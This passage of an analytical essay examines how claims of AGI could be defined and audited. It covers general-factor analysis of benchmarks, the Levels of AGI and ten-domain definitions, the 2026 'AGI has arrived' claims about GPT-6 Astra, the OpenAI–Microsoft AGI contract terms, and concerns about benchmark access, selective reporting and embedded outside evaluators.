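3. A computer then finds the weights that make the weighted sum of the three scores vary as much as possible between models (the squares of the weights must add up to 1). Here they are 0.62, 0.56 and 0.56.

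That weighted sum is the general score. It accounts for 84% of the variation in the table, so it can replace the three numbers without losing much information.

E doesn't fit because it can only output moves in its own game, so it has no marks on any test. If the analyst counts the blanks as zeros, E gets a general score of −3.5, the same as anything else that can't take the tests.

Adding E's own game as a fourth test doesn't help. If the four language models score 10, 20, 20 and 30 at it and E scores 100, the game's correlation with arithmetic is 0.95 among the language models. It falls to −0.56 when E is included with a score of zero for arithmetic. The general factor therefore depended partly on which systems the analyst chose to compare. The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a Capabilities Index for language models. It requires at least four benchmark results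 before it gives a model a score, and it warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field.

### Why the scores rise together

Scores on different tests correlate more strongly among language models than among people. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) compared 591 models on 12 tests, from school arithmetic to medical knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. One general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with usually 40 to 50% in people.

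Gignac had argued earlier that AGI should mean this pattern of correlations, not a human level of ability. By that definition, a group of weak models would show AGI if the models that were better at one thing were better at everything. However, Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability", partly because none of the tests involved spatial reasoning, and they left open whether the models show intelligence or only achievement.

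Benchmark scores can correlate without any general ability, for several reasons. Later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything. Models train on much of the same internet text. Larger models do better on all kinds of tests, and in Ilić and Gignac's data the general factor had a correlation of 0.54 with model size. Companies also know which benchmarks people look at and train for them.

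Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested the first of these explanations. For 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation. When he removed each benchmark's linear trend over time, the share fell to 77%, so time explains some of the pattern but not most of it. His calculation can't separate a shared ability from shared training data, because models from around the same time also have similar data.

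Krakauer also thinks the general factor has been weakening. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% for models from the year after March 2023 and 64% for those released after September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. He concludes that AI is heading towards diversity rather than AGI. The 64% comes from only four models, though, and he calls his statistics provisional, so I'd treat it as a hint.

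Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component accounts for about half the variation across its benchmarks. A second, smaller component favours models that are good at long tasks with software and weak at vision and mathematics, and Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. The essay contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each because customers want all of them. Both worlds would produce nearly the same scores. The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product.

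In an extreme version of the contingent world, five companies each sell a bundle of separate hand-written programs, one for every test, and the richer companies have improved all their programs. Test scores will be almost perfectly correlated across companies. Factor analysis will find a very strong general factor, which measures the companies' budgets.

So E's auditor can infer little from a high general score about how E will do on a new kind of test. Epoch AI's essay suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether its scores correlate with those on other benchmarks. The essay acknowledges that outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what was in its training data.

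### Levels of AGI

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scheme called Levels of AGI, which keeps breadth and performance apart. They judged systems by what they can do and not by the processes inside them. They divided systems into narrow and general, and ranked each kind on the same ladder. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds for general systems:

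| Level | Performance across most tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

If E beats the best human players, it belongs at or near the top of the narrow column, along with AlphaGo, which Morris and colleagues classed as "Virtuoso Narrow AI". In the general column, the best language models of 2024 were only "Emerging AGI". Because the columns are separate, a company can't use a very high score in one to support a claim about the other.

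Having only two columns is a weakness. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to this because they think generality comes in degrees, and that they propose five levels of it. Their levels would distinguish AlphaZero's training method, which worked on three board games, from a system that can handle office work in general. The phrase "most tasks" also needs care, because the level a system reaches depends on the list of tasks, as it did with the no-free-lunch theorems.

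The scheme also requires data that hardly anyone has. Nobody can place a model at the 50th percentile of skilled adults without testing skilled adults on the same tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on Levels of AGI, finds that existing benchmarks neither cover the full range of human cognition nor include solid comparisons with people.

### Ten domains at ten points each

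Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, were more specific. For them, an AI counts as AGI if the range and level of its mental abilities at least equal those of a well-educated adult. For the list of abilities they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built up from a century of factor analysis. It gave them ten domains, each worth 10 points:

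| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The domains break down into smaller abilities with sample questions. For long-term storage, an examiner might ask the model to recall the ending of a story it read the day before. There is no fixed set of questions, which makes it harder for a company to train for the test. People mark the abilities by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two markers may reach different totals, and a sceptic and an enthusiast could honestly end up several points apart.

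"A Definition of AGI" calls the ability profile of current AI models "jagged" and warns that strength in one domain can hide weakness in another. For example, a model that can't store memories can appear to do so when its developers feed it a very long record of the conversation, a workaround the paper calls a "capability contortion". An average can also hide a weakness, since a system that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. The paper therefore recommends reporting the whole profile along with the total.

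Critics think this doesn't go far enough. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the points lets excellence in one domain make up for a complete lack of ability in another. GPT-5's ordinary average is 57%, but its geometric mean, which low scores pull down more sharply, is 0% because it scores zero in one domain. If that zero is counted as 1%, the geometric mean is about 39%. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that retains nothing from one session to the next is generally intelligent, however fast it is.

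The definition itself leaves less room for argument, since it sets AGI at 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats the 2025 result as a plain failure to qualify, because the standard is parity across the whole profile. It also notes that the definition does not specify whether a system that performs only when prompted would qualify.

E would score close to zero, since nearly every question requires reading, seeing or hearing something other than its board. That score would be right as a judgment of E's generality, but it wouldn't measure how well E plays. ARC-AGI puzzles also count for little on this scale. Hendrycks and colleagues put them under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already had 7 of the 10 points, so a perfect score in that category would have raised its total from 57 to 60.

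### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the briefing its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, he expected people to later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived".

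The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. The society, which has links to a long-running academic conference on AGI, collected the public evidence itself. Astra's best-known result was on ARC-AGI-3, where it scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness. OpenAI also reported that it scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and did less well on tests of practical work, scoring 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench (office workflows).

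The society excluded OpenAI's newly announced proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A different, unreleased model produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it. If E's company lists the achievements of three products to support a claim about one, the auditor should count only the achievements of that one.

The society then compared Astra with tests proposed over the decades, including Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain by its design. For both, the table cites evidence from earlier GPT models but no result for Astra. Overall, the society found that no accepted empirical test for AGI exists. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, thinks none ever will, and told Information Age that the "general" in the name probably rules out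 a single test. He described ARC-AGI-3 as a test of one specific part of intelligence.

ARC Prize took the same position on its own benchmark. By the time it launched ARC-AGI-3 in March, it had warned that a saturated score would not prove AGI. The best model scored 0.5% that month, so critics cannot accuse the foundation of changing the standard after Astra met it.

Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He referred instead to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had set out for a bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027, with Brundage taking the optimistic side. Eight successes would count as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and turning published proofs into a form a computer can check. Others are much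 harder, such as writing a Pulitzer-worthy book or making a Nobel-worthy discovery.

The standards on offer differ so much that a verdict on Astra depends mainly on which one a judge picks:

| Standard | Needed to pass | Public evidence about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Mixed scores on practical work, and none from OpenAI on its own test of paid work |
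| Levels of AGI, "Competent" | Match the median skilled adult on most tasks | Excellent scores on many tests, few of them with a sample of skilled adults |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Full marks in ten domains | GPT-5's 57% is a year old, and Astra's games bear on only one domain |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks | New games and formal proofs look close, and the prizes do not |

### The case for accepting the claim

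The consultancy Forrester accepts a limited form of the claim that AGI has arrived. Its report *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* criticises Huang for failing to define the term, but thinks the sceptics make a worse mistake by raising the standard for AGI. It argues that several of Marcus and Brundage's tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. It also complains that Marcus, after helping to write *A Definition of AGI*, shifted the debate to the ten tasks.

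A defender of Brockman could build on this as follows:

1. General intelligence means the kind of ability that ordinary people have. Ordinary people don't win Nobel prizes, so a standard that requires one is not a standard for general intelligence.
2. Astra is one model. It writes software, solves research mathematics, operates a computer and drafts legal documents, whereas AlphaZero needed a fresh network for each board game.
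3. It learned private games without instructions, and took fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. That is what critics of game programs had been asking for since Pell.
4. Its worst remaining gap is memory, and the software around it makes up for much of that. People keep diaries.

The first step seems right to me, and it answers several common objections. The third step is the best evidence anyone has produced that an artificial system is general. In the terms of E's announcement, Astra has a much stronger claim to generality than any game program on record.

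The argument is weakest at the second step, because a list of accomplishments doesn't show that Astra can do "most tasks". Its top scores are on problems with answers that a computer can check. Its scores on messier work are lower, and without human scores on the same tasks, no one can tell whether its 41.4% on AutomationBench is below the average office worker's score or well above it. Combined indexes aren't much help either. Live Science reports that Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages a range of tests. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the same score, despite Astra's huge gain at learning new games. On the same firm's version of GDPval, a test of work tasks from 44 occupations, Astra's ranking fell.

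The fourth step depends on what the memory has to do. Summaries of the last few hours are enough for a game, but an employee also builds up skill over years, and Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that long records can replace this skill.

A defender can still call Astra "Competent" in the sense of Levels of AGI, but nobody has the data to confirm or refute this. Brockman left the definition open, so his statement is closer to a report of his impressions than to a testable claim.

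### A contract that turned on the word

For several years OpenAI had a more pressing reason to define AGI, because its agreements with Microsoft, its largest investor, gave Microsoft rights that would change once OpenAI reached AGI. The charter's definition was hard to apply. According to press reports, a 2023 agreement instead defined AGI as systems capable of generating at least $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* more or less points out that an iPhone would have qualified.

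In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. OpenAI could still declare that it had built AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel's verdict or 2030, whichever came first.

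OpenAI would save a great deal of money if the panel confirmed that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft would lose that money, so each company had a reason to examine the other's evidence, roughly as opposing sides do in court. The process could have produced the first AGI audit with consequences, but it would have needed a written definition of AGI, rules for access and a way of choosing panel members whom both sides trusted.

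The companies changed the terms again on 27 April 2026, before the panel had anything to verify. The revenue payments now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", as quoted in Tech Trenches, a newsletter highly critical of OpenAI. At the Astra launch, Brockman said that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". If he is right, a declaration of AGI no longer costs Microsoft anything, and the panel has nothing left to decide.

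Tech Trenches notes that the two dates are 129 days apart and says that they show the order of events, not a motive. That seems fair, but the revision did make it less risky to claim AGI. Under the October terms, a company president who announced AGI would have invited a formal examination and a dispute with his largest investor, whereas in September he had to answer only to journalists and critics.

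Brockman's company still had something to gain, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Huang's company sells AI chips. The critics have smaller interests of their own, and neither Marcus nor Brundage should judge a result that decides their bet.

### Test questions, access and embedded evaluators

Money also affects who holds the test questions. In January 2025 Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the creation of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Epoch AI held back a separate set of problems to check whether OpenAI had trained on the others. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, but a company that commissions a test, holds many of the answers and then advertises its score is asking for a lot of trust. E's auditor should therefore pay for the questions or find a funder with no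 stake in the result.

Companies also choose which results to publish. OpenAI left GDPval out of the launch materials, although it had created the test and no other test it runs comes closer to its charter's definition of AGI. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, noticed that OpenAI had changed several figures after publication, including the hallucination rate, which went from 4.2% to 2.0% and back. They suspected "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test with slightly different prompts, software or computing power to get the best score.

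An outsider who can only send inputs to Astra cannot check this, because the record of discarded runs is in the company's logs. That is a practical reason to agree with Casper and colleagues that black-box access is not enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* does note that black-box access carries less risk than stronger forms. A company that hands over its weights might lose control of them. But Astra has already passed many black-box tests, and the remaining doubts are about how it passed them.

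In September 2026 the companies offered more. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both said that they would let outside evaluators work inside their companies, with the access that employees have. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes the reply on 18 September from the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes the testing organisation METR and an institute that Brundage founded. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell were among dozens of people who signed its letter. The signatories asked for these conditions:

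- the same access to systems, data, tools and premises as the company's own assessors
- a direct line to the board
- freedom to publish the findings
- protection from retaliation
- evaluators with different specialities and points of view at each company

These conditions, particularly the right to publish, go further than those in an ordinary audit contract. Pay is the harder problem. An evaluator who spends a year inside OpenAI may come to see things as the company does, even if someone else pays them. Using several evaluators with different outlooks would partly address this.

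Amodei and Altman made their offers in order to assess risk, and nobody has proposed that embedded evaluators should judge claims of AGI. But the evaluators could do much of the checking. With an employee's access, they could look up how many practice games a model had played before it was tested on ARC-AGI-3, and how many times the company ran each test before announcing the score.
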